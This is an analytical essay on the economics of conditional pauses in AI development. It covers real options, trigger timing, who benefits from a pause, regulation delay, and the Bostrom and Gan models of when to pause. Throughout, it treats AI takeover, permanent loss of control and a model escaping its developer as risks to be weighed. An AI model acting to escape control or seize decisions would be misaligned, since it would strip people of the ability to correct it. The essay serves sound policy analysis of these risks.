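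An AI developer can influence both the danger of its model and the signal that is supposed to reveal that danger, because it builds the model and usually decides which tests to run and how hard to look for dangerous abilities. By contrast, a trader in financial options can't improve the underlying share, and the market shows the share's price whatever the trader does.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is rigidity: narrow goals, milestones and strict deadlines, all set in advance. Their critics considered these difficulties a matter of implementation. Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that abandoning projects efficiently has a strategic downside, because a firm that stops on schedule will give up opportunities it discovered along the way. Similarly, a strict trigger for pausing AI development will sometimes stop a model that another month's work would have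 made safe. Clauses that let the developer weigh each case afresh avoid this problem, but they also remove the clear point at which it must decide whether to pause.

A written trigger that halts training automatically and is set well below the dangerous level nearly meets all three requirements. A promise to consider pausing if models become too dangerous meets only the first, and only weakly.

### When the right expires

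Most business options have no fixed expiry date. Adner and Levinthal note that this can lead people to overvalue them, since an option that lasts longer is worth more and nobody can prove that it has expired. McDonald and Siegel's threshold formula also assumes that the option never expires, so it is a poor guide to a pause that has to come within months.

Suppose harm occurs *m* months after a model first meets the trigger condition, and the people in charge need *d* months to detect that the condition has been met and decide what to do. If *d* is greater than *m*, the option is worthless for preventing that harm, no matter how large the harm is or how accurate the test is. A late pause might still prevent later harms.

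Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold safety margin and called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose, for example, that effective compute grows steadily at tenfold a year. The margin then lasts 9.3 months, and tests come 7.2 months apart. In the worst case, the model reaches the warning level just after a test, and nobody notices until the next test. If the company then takes six weeks to check the result and decide, *d* is 8.6 months, and the company stops about three weeks before the margin runs out.

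Now suppose progress is twice as fast, so that a tenfold increase takes six months. The gap lasts 4.7 months and tests come every 3.6 months. The company still takes six weeks to decide, so *d* is 5.0 months and the pause comes about ten days too late. Testing by compute automatically speeds up detection as progress speeds up, but it doesn't shorten the time the company takes to decide.

The company could preserve the option by halting as soon as the test gives a warning and deliberating afterwards. In the faster case, that would reduce *d* to 3.6 months, leaving about a month. But every false alarm would then stop work at least briefly. Cheap restarts help here too, by making it affordable to halt before checking the warning.

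If nobody knows *m*, the value of the pause depends on the chance that *m* exceeds *d*. A developer with a 50 percent chance of acting in time should count only half of the harm that a timely pause would prevent.

### Who holds the option and who gains from it

The owner of a financial option collects the gain from using it, but a company that pauses loses revenue while mostly protecting people outside the company. Suppose a pause costs the company an unrecoverable 30 and averts an expected loss of 100, of which 10 would fall on the company, 50 on other people in its country and 40 on people abroad. Even if everyone agrees on these figures, the company has no financial reason to pause, because it would spend 30 to save 10.

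A government that counts everyone in the country would save 60 for a cost of 30. This ratio of 2 equals the threshold in the case with 20 percent volatility, so the government would be just willing to act. A group of states that included everyone affected would save 100, more than three times the cost, and would have a clear case for pausing.

The holders with the best reasons to pause are also likely to be the slowest. A company's board can meet tomorrow, but a government may need to establish the facts, find the legal authority and survive a court challenge. If that takes four months, *d* in the slower of the two cases rises to 11.2 months, and the government misses a 9.3-month window that the company would have met. A group of states would also need its members to agree, including any that expected to gain from continued development.

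A government can reduce this problem by doing its slow work before the trigger is met. It can choose the condition, require regular tests and oblige the company to halt on a warning, leaving only the decision about when to resume for later. The company would then use the option on behalf of people who have no say in its decisions. But the rule would bind only companies under that government's authority, and if others can continue, the pause may avert much less than 100.

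## Waiting to build or waiting to regulate

A government that writes a pause rule early, so that it can act in time, also commits itself before it knows much about the danger. Some opponents of AI regulation use real options to argue that this is a mistake. Their argument has the same form as the argument for delaying AI.

### The same argument with opposite conclusions

The case for delaying development has four premises:

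1. Nobody yet knows whether much more capable AI will do great harm.
2. Some of that harm would be permanent.
3. Waiting will reveal more about the harm, or give people time to prevent it.
4. Most of AI's benefits will still be available after the wait.

The case for delaying regulation also has four:

1. Nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, or which rules would prevent them.
2. Bad rules are hard to repeal, and the growth lost under them doesn't come back.
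3. Waiting will reveal where the problems are.
4. Governments will still be able to act after the wait.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a strong version of the claim that the harm would be permanent. They expect that AI able to do all valuable work would take over society's main decisions, and that people could not reverse this because AI's abilities would grow so much faster than their own. People would therefore have to get the AI's goals right beforehand, with "no room for trial and error". In their model, a planner who can't reduce the risk of extinction to zero may prefer not to develop such AI. But they mainly recommend spending far more on safety research.

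In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues for delaying regulation. Rinehart says a regulator holds a "regulatory real option" because it can act now or keep its authority in reserve, and that the value of a new rule has to include its effect on that flexibility. The essay quotes two economists who say the choice is always between adopting now and deferring the decision, never between adopting and not adopting. The same quotation could also be used to argue for delaying AI.

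Rinehart's argument only works if a rule would be hard to undo, but Rinehart doesn't explain why it would be. If repeal were easy, a regulator would lose little by trying a rule and dropping it. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, the American law on environmental reviews, which took effect in 1970. The essay says that the law's drawbacks were obvious almost from the start, yet serious attempts to reform it are recent.

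One can accept the first three premises of both arguments, since bad rules can last and AI's harms can be permanent. The two sides disagree about what will still be possible after the wait. Rinehart answers the objection that society can't wait by listing existing rules and powers, including consumer protection law, the power to recall products, and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Rinehart adds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

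These answers are reasonable for harms that lead to complaints and that a court can stop, and Rinehart is mainly arguing against hurried legislation by American states. But the answers don't work for permanent harm. A recall can't retrieve copied weights, and detecting a takeover is no use once nobody can reverse it. The case for delaying development has a similar weakness, because someone who dies waiting for a treatment that AI would have found can't benefit from it later.

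### Permanent damage and sunk prevention

Economists had a similar dispute about climate change in the 1990s. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, published in a journal in 2000) describes two irreversibilities with opposite implications for when to act. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years even if emissions fall sharply, and some damage to ecosystems is permanent, which is a reason to act early. But a power company that has fitted scrubbers to its chimneys can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to matter less than people feared, which is a reason to wait. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits ignores both, and is therefore biased against early action by omitting the permanent damage and toward it by omitting the sunk spending.

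Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between the two. According to Pindyck's summary, the prospect of faster learning justifies lower emissions today if the policy involves no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, that prospect can justify either lower or higher emissions today.

Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the classic argument for caution doesn't automatically apply to global warming. It does apply if, without further learning, society would later want to push emissions below zero but be unable to. For AI, the corresponding question is whether people will want to withdraw capabilities they have already released, or only to stop adding new ones.

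Pindyck's own model favours waiting. In its main numerical example, a country can make a one-time payment of $2 billion to permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollutant decays at 2 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and this amount changes randomly with 20 percent volatility. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy would be justified once the damage exceeded $16 a ton, but Pindyck's threshold is $32, so the country should wait. At 40 percent volatility, the threshold is about $60.

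Longer-lasting damage lowers the threshold. If the pollutant never decayed, the threshold would be about $11 under the ordinary rule and about $21 under Pindyck's. But uncertainty still roughly doubles it, as it did for the firm deciding whether to invest. In this model, greater uncertainty delays the policy however long the damage lasts. The same is true when damage rises faster than the amount of pollution.

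This result depends on the policy being permanent and its entire cost being sunk. If the country could drop the policy at any time and stop paying, it should act at $16, with no extra margin for uncertainty. Like the investment model, this one also leaves out sudden jumps. Under other assumptions, Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find no simple effect of irreversibility when uncertainty is small, because the two kinds of irreversibility offset each other.

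A pause in AI development is much easier to end than Pindyck's policy. Ending a pause after three months doesn't recover the lost time, and restarting has costs, but it prevents further delay. A licensing agency with its own staff, or a rule that leads companies to cancel data centres, is more like the scrubbers. Pindyck also reports that a 1994 study by Kolstad found temporary emission cuts better than permanent ones. People who worry about rules outliving their purpose therefore have a reason to prefer a pause that expires unless renewed.

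### Where the information comes from

Supporters of delaying AI development and supporters of delaying regulation both expect to learn something by waiting. During a pause in development, people can still learn from research and existing models. They can also learn from building and using new models if only regulation is delayed. How much this difference matters depends on whether AI's dangers can be discovered through study or only through use.

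Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people can learn how risky a new technology is just by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but could cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one, and people learn this at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

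Suppose a sector would produce *N* with the new technology and *O* with the old one. When the possible damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, the sector should switch once

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*)].

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, *μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and *η* is the chance that the sector would then be unable to switch back. The bracket is the lasting loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which equals the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. *D* is the damage per unit of the new technology's output, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g* and *G* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

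If every sector could always switch back, *η* and the right side would be zero. Each sector should then switch as soon as the new technology was better, so all the delay in this model comes from irreversibility.

The values that Acemoglu and Lensman chose imply a long delay. They assume a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and damage of one to five times a sector's output, with half the sectors using the technology unable to switch back. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where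 the damage would be smaller than the output, however, faster progress brings adoption forward. Learning is also slow, since 20 years without a disaster would only reduce the chance of one from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

Companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy in the paper is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough, while letting companies in other sectors decide for themselves.

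Gans makes a different assumption about learning. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. The planner therefore learns nothing without using AI, and must use it everywhere to be sure of discovering any harm. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers may discover the harm whether or not anyone uses AI.

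The table shows results from his model for illustrative numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period is given 90 percent of the weight of the first, and a laboratory discovers a real harm half the time. The last two columns show how widely the planner should use AI in the first period.

| How people discover harm | Can they stop using AI later? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
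|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | Everywhere | Nowhere |
| By using AI | Yes | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| By using AI | No | 69% of the economy | 45% of the economy |
| In a laboratory | Yes | Everywhere | Nowhere |
| In a laboratory | No | Nowhere | Nowhere |

At a 27 percent chance of harm, the planner expects a loss from using AI in the first period. Using it everywhere is still worthwhile if people can stop later, because the planner learns whether to continue. If people can't stop, the planner should use AI in only part of the economy, since wider use reveals more but also leaves more people stuck with AI if it proves harmful. For the same reason, a planner who puts the chance at 20 percent and would otherwise have used AI everywhere should limit its use. Waiting completely is best when researchers can find the harm in a laboratory and use is irreversible, which is close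 to Acemoglu and Lensman's case.

Gans is concerned with fairly ordinary harms, such as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. These are hard to assess without real use, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his article. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot makes cheating easier, but not how schools will have adapted five years later. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), he recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of a pause.

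The argument fails for a takeover because it assumes the planner can see the harm and then decide what to do in the second period. If the first clear signal is the catastrophe itself, nobody can make that decision. Planners could still learn from small failures if stronger models fail in similar ways. Tewari makes a similar point about business pilots, which are worthwhile when what the company learns from trying a model remains useful after that model is replaced. Nobody knows how far lessons about today's models will apply to much more capable ones.

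Acemoglu and Lensman also study the adoption of AI, as does Gans, whereas a conditional pause would mainly stop development. Schools and companies could go on using existing models, and people could go on learning about their effects, but they couldn't learn about models that nobody has built yet.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes a corresponding distinction between the danger from each month a model is in operation and the danger from each step to a stronger model. A pause removes only the second kind while it lasts. The paper also compares different uses of the computing power that a pause frees. If all of it goes to serving customers, the developer gains no safety knowledge from its own research during the pause. The paper's main scenario assumes that devoting all of a developer's computing power to safety research would halve the danger about every 2.9 months.

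### A limit on speed

A regulator may not know whether the important information will come from building or from waiting, or what a developer has already learned in private. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo look for rules that work tolerably well despite this uncertainty. They consider a developer that learns about a technology while developing it and wants to go further than society does. They judge each rule by its worst case, the result for society if the developer learned in the least favorable way.

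The worst case involves "weak optimism." Suppose one more step of development is worth 10 if the technology is safe and costs society 100 if it is harmful, but the developer would bear only 40 of that cost. Society should stop once the chance of harm exceeds about 9 percent, but the developer will continue until it reaches 20 percent. If the evidence always leaves the chance at 19 percent, the developer will never stop. A tax that rises steadily with development can fail badly here.

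The best rule in the model charges the developer a fixed fee and lets it proceed freely up to a hard limit. Below the limit, the developer can react to bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop, society would want it to stop too, because the developer is more eager to continue than society is. At the limit, it must stop regardless of what it believes. If the regulator is also learning, it should move the limit as its beliefs change.

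Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by building and by waiting. The best rule is then an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has. This guarantees that society does at least as well as under that direct control, whatever the developer privately learns, and no other rule can guarantee more.

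The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the speed limit, as it might with a promise, because it never reaches a point where another rule would clearly serve it better. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that has this property and also gives the best guarantee. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the cap, that its aims don't change, and that there is only one developer.

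Irreversibility matters here as much as it does for Acemoglu and Lensman. In both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, the technology can advance but never go back, so restraint now preserves the option to stop at a lower level.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how fast AI should advance. They consider the 2023 letter calling for a pause premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is fairly weak evidence that the letter was wrong at the time. In the earlier training example, a developer facing a 15 percent chance of disaster would still avoid it 85 percent of the time.

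### A conditional pause between the two camps

A conditional pause lets building continue until the trigger is met, which gives each camp part of what it wants. It works best for harms that people can see coming before they become permanent. Ordinary law can usually deal with visible, reversible harms afterwards, and the trigger will not help with permanent harms that come without warning.

Acemoglu and Lensman's restriction would keep the technology out of dangerous sectors until there was enough evidence of safety, while a conditional pause allows development until there is enough evidence of danger. If the tests are uninformative, the restriction stays in place and the pause never starts.

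A conditional pause is more abrupt than an adaptive speed limit, because it may leave development unrestricted just below the trigger and stop it completely just above. That is the best speed limit only if a regulator running the technology itself would also have gone at full speed and then stopped. A regulator that grew gradually more worried would probably have slowed down earlier.

People who want to delay development object that a conditional pause relies on trial and error. Researchers learn more about the danger from each new model, but each one also brings them closer to a system that nobody can control. If Growiec and Prettner are right, a trigger helps only if it stops development before the first system capable of taking over. Nobody has seen such a system, so researchers have no example from which to work out where that point is.

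Those who want to delay regulation object that a trigger requires a government to decide today which capability will matter in several years. If it chooses badly, the testing rules and the agency that enforces them may remain long after everyone has recognised the mistake. They can also cite *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), which finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. But that remedy works only if courts still function after the harm and the company can pay.

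The objection about lasting rules is weaker against a conditional pause than against an immediate one, because the pause itself, the most expensive part, never happens if the trigger isn't met. Rinehart also concedes that a regulator's freedom to wait looks like uncertainty to the companies it regulates, and that they often want clear rules. Companies would know in advance what evidence would stop their work if the government published a trigger instead of just keeping its powers in reserve.

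## Whether a pause is worth more now or later

Whoever publishes a trigger has to decide how early it should stop development. The choice matters most if pause time is limited. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated in August 2026 that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. On that estimate, a government that refuses to fall behind China could pause for about a year, and would want to do so when it does the most good.

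### The case for saving the pause

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander described a "surgical pause" in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The pause should come just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the strongest models to study, and last almost as long as the lead over competitors. For example, Western companies about to build dangerous AI should pause for slightly less than two years if China is two years behind. Alexander acknowledged that people might not know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Supporters of the idea suggested being very conservative about both, which presumably means pausing earlier and for less time than the ideal.

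Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these problems, so he expects that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, would greatly reduce the risk.

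Amodei's argument is a good reason for having waited until 2026 but a poor one for waiting longer, and Amodei himself wants to slow down now. A developer that accepts his argument and still wants to save its pause for later has to explain what researchers could learn from next year's models that they can't learn from this year's.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a more general case for moving fast first. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The patient may reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure most of what kills them.

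Bostrom adopts a "person-affecting" standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

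His second model allows a delay, during which safety work reduces the risk but people go on dying. Let *b* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *a* the rate after a successful launch, and *k* the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If all three are constant, life expectancy is highest when people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *k*).

The table applies this rule to Bostrom's life expectancies and a starting risk of 50 percent.

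| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow safety progress favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves too little, while very fast progress favours a short delay because the safety work is soon done. Bostrom finds this pattern across a wide range of parameter values, and most of the delays he calculates are shorter than ten years. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the delay, and expecting life after the launch to be much better shortens it, though only up to a point.

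Bostrom concludes that people should often move quickly to the required capability and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This assumes that a developer can hold a very capable model during the pause without much danger. If thieves can copy the model, or it can escape from its developer, much of the risk may arrive before the pause. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

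The person-affecting premise matters even more. If future generations also count, extinction destroys far more than the lives of people now alive, while a ten-year delay harms those generations comparatively little. Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work found even very long delays could be best on that view. His new paper is therefore a response to people who oppose a long pause for the sake of those alive today. Someone who supports a long pause for the sake of everyone who might ever live can accept all of the paper's arithmetic and still support one.

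There is also a version of this plan for companies. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) says Alexander wants to keep open the option for safety-minded companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, then use the lead to make it safe. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same plan as openly trying to dominate the field. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), however, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

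### The case for pausing at once

The AI Futures Project now rejects the idea that a well-timed one-year pause would be enough. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States will probably need an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but no faster than they had to.

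On this view, the amount of pause available isn't fixed. A country that uses some of its pause now might reach an agreement that provides much more, whereas one that saves its whole year for the end will have no time left to negotiate.

The group was less certain in August. Some members thought that slowing aggressively right away would be clearly good, and others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good. The group's argument for waiting was that time is worth more late in development, when the risk is higher and AI models are better research assistants. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether the milestone has arrived when companies pass the next one. Starting early would also give officials practice and set a precedent.

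The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to anything short of stopping. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that the driver should stop, because slowing to 50 km/h doesn't help much if nobody knows where the edge is. He is criticizing Amodei, whose company has promised not to use each new frontier model for capability research during its first 14 days. Häggström assumes that six more generations will lead to a model that nobody can stop, and calculates that the promise would delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

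Lifland expects less than that. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a 14-day wait for every model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks, while research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they show why a pause's announced length is a poor measure of the time it gains.

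Häggström's fog is a problem for the surgical pause because that plan requires stopping near the edge. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that nobody can pause "on a dime", and the danger will keep growing in the time it takes to stop. The post also questions whether "pausing credit" is limited. One pause might make the next one easier, since officials would have built the machinery and the public would have seen that a pause is possible.

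Readers of the post disagreed about this. One pointed to Covid restrictions, which may have left people less willing to accept such measures again. Another thought that pausing while the risk was still low might let China catch up and discredit the idea of pausing, and gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. A third noted how quickly the American government had just imposed controls on one of Anthropic's models, and took this as evidence that it could also stop development quickly. Someone replied that halting a model's release leaves its developer free to build the next one.

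A company could limit its losses from pausing too early by treating the pause as a trial. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume the research if others don't follow. The company would still lose some of its lead.

### What a month of pause saves

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan quantifies the choice of when to pause. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months in the model and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as permanently losing control of AI.

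Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't yet happened. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to 75 percent. Suppose a lab pauses for a short time and then continues exactly as it would have done. Each month of pause reduces the cumulative hazard by

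*mA* − *w*.

Here *m* is monthly safety learning, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard from keeping the present model in operation during a pause. The product *mA* is the benefit of learning.

In Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, so a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At the start, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month of pause saves 0.117. Gan's formulas give the following values for a pause that starts later.

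| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Benefit of learning (*mA*) | Hazard of standing still (*w*) | Saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The saving turns negative at month 15.9. By then the existing model is already dangerous, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. The change comes quickly because development accelerates. Capability rises through the upper half of its range in roughly the last three months, which account for three quarters of the total hazard.

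The value of a pause also depends on how the lab uses its computing power during it. If the lab moves its research computing power to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, a one-month pause at the start saves 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and pausing remains worthwhile only until month 14.8.

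A long pause lowers the risk by less per month than a short one, because each month removes a share of a hazard that earlier months have already reduced. Suppose the lab pauses for a year, moves its research computing power to safety work, and then resumes at its original pace. Starting the pause immediately leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. By the same formulas, starting in month 12 leaves about 31 percent, and starting in month 15 leaves about 50 percent. Starting in month 17 leaves about 81 percent, which is worse than never pausing.

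The main inputs (the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of lead) are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group offered its risk figures "for the sake of example" and guessed that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the start and chose *m* to match. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an assumption and isn't evidence that pausing works.

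Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave between 5 and 10 percent, and a forecasting group that gave 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and everything else in the scenario stayed the same, a one-month pause at the start would save about 0.009 instead of 0.117, but the saving would still turn negative at month 15.9 because *A* and *w* would shrink in proportion.

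Month 0 is the date on which AI fully automates software engineering. In August, members of the AI Futures Project gave median forecasts for that date ranging from 2027 to 2030. Gan's result supports pausing as soon as AI reaches that milestone, which is itself a conditional pause with an early trigger. The result doesn't show that pausing in December 2026 would be better. But because the hazard climbs from negligible to extreme over the following 18 months, a government that needs a year to detect the milestone and agree on a response would lose much of the benefit.

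### When waiting to pause pays

The formula leaves out the main reason to save a pause for later, that safety research may improve as models do. Gan adds this and the possibility that lessons from weak models lose their value as models become stronger. The table compares a twelve-month pause that starts immediately with one that starts on the best date. During the pause, the lab moves its research computing power to safety, and afterwards it resumes development at its original pace.

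| Productivity of safety research at the end of the period | Knowledge that remains useful across the period | Best start (month) | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once (percentage points) | Fall in risk from the best start (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0.0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0.0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
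| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting has a noticeable benefit only if research becomes more productive and early discoveries lose their value. If early discoveries keep their value, the lab should start at once, even if research productivity triples. This is because capability rises slowly at first, so most of the improvement in research arrives in the final months, along with most of the danger. If early discoveries lose their value but research doesn't become more productive, the best starting date moves by only two months and the gain is negligible.

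Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that lessons from weak models might not transfer to stronger ones, and that researchers might learn more from stronger models. If so, a surgical pause in month 9.2 reduces the risk by only 3.1 percentage points more than an immediate one. Both reduce it by more than 44 percentage points.

Even in this case, starting late does more harm than starting early. Gan calculates that starting in month 13.5 would lower the risk by 43.2 points. A lab that starts about four months after the best date therefore loses 4.7 points of risk reduction, while one that starts nine months too early loses 3.1. This favours an early start for anyone who doubts they can recognise the right moment.

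A slower transition strengthens the case for waiting. With a full-speed period of 36 months, fading knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21.3, for a gain of about one point. If research also improves, the best start is month 26.1, and pausing then lowers the risk by 50.0 points instead of 43.8. Someone who expects slow progress and doubts that today's safety research will apply to much stronger models has a real reason to save the pause. That reason is much weaker if progress is as fast as Amodei reports.

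These comparisons count only the risk of catastrophe. An early pause also delays every later improvement in AI, including any that would save the people in Bostrom's argument.

### Promising both a risk limit and an end date

Governments may want to promise the public that the danger will never exceed some level, and promise companies that a pause will end before rivals overtake them. Gan calls the first promise a risk ceiling and the second a development deadline. Governments can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

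In the scenario, the ceiling is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had learned anything about making it safe. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. A lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would need at least 17.2 months to do so, at the productivity Gan assumes. If actual productivity is *a* times that value, the time required is at least

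17.2 / *a* months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. The lab therefore can't keep both promises if *a* is below about 0.57. With half the assumed productivity, it would need more than 34 months. Changing the date of the pause wouldn't help, because researchers can't produce the necessary knowledge in time.

An *a* above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the lab also needs computing power to develop the model. Gan describes one plan that works whenever *a* is at least 0.69. The lab spends a year entirely on safety research, then develops the model at its original pace and puts all its spare computing power into more safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. However, customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Gan doesn't establish whether any plan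 can keep both promises when *a* is between 0.57 and 0.69.

With better evidence, a regulator could keep both promises at less loss to customers. If it could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, it would need only 7.5 months of initial learning, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value. No regulator can rule out lower productivity today, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

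A government that makes both promises anyway will have to break one. If it enforces the ceiling with the controls Gan simulates, halving productivity raises the delay from 12 months to 25, or longer under a different assumption about the danger. If it instead fixes how much computing power goes to research, it can keep to its dates, but the risk may be far higher than it promised. A company has the same problem if it says it will pause until its model is safe and won't lose its lead.

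The ceiling also guarantees less safety than it seems to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would stay within the ceiling but still give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan described above does much better only because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

However, the ceiling rules out the latest pauses. At full speed, the hazard exceeds the ceiling in month 13.1, so a lab that plans to pause in month 15 will already have broken the promise.

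### What accumulates during a pause

Opponents of early pauses often point to the risk of an overhang. Karnofsky feared that chips and methods would accumulate under a ban and cause a jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Alexander explained in 2023 that such a jump would be dangerous because people need many small steps to find and fix mistakes.

Gan's scenario shows how large this effect could be. The lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is pausing. If the lab pauses for the first year and then puts half its computing power back into capability research, as before, it reaches the final milestone only 5.2 months late, which is less than half the length of the pause.

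The same growth can free computing power for safety research. After a year, the lab has four times as much computing power, and Gan calculates that it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half. That leaves three eighths of the total for safety work or customers. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent without a pause, 15 percent if the lab pauses at the start and then keeps to its original pace, and 20 percent if it pauses slightly later and then catches up as fast as it can. In this scenario, then, the overhang removes only a small part of the benefit.

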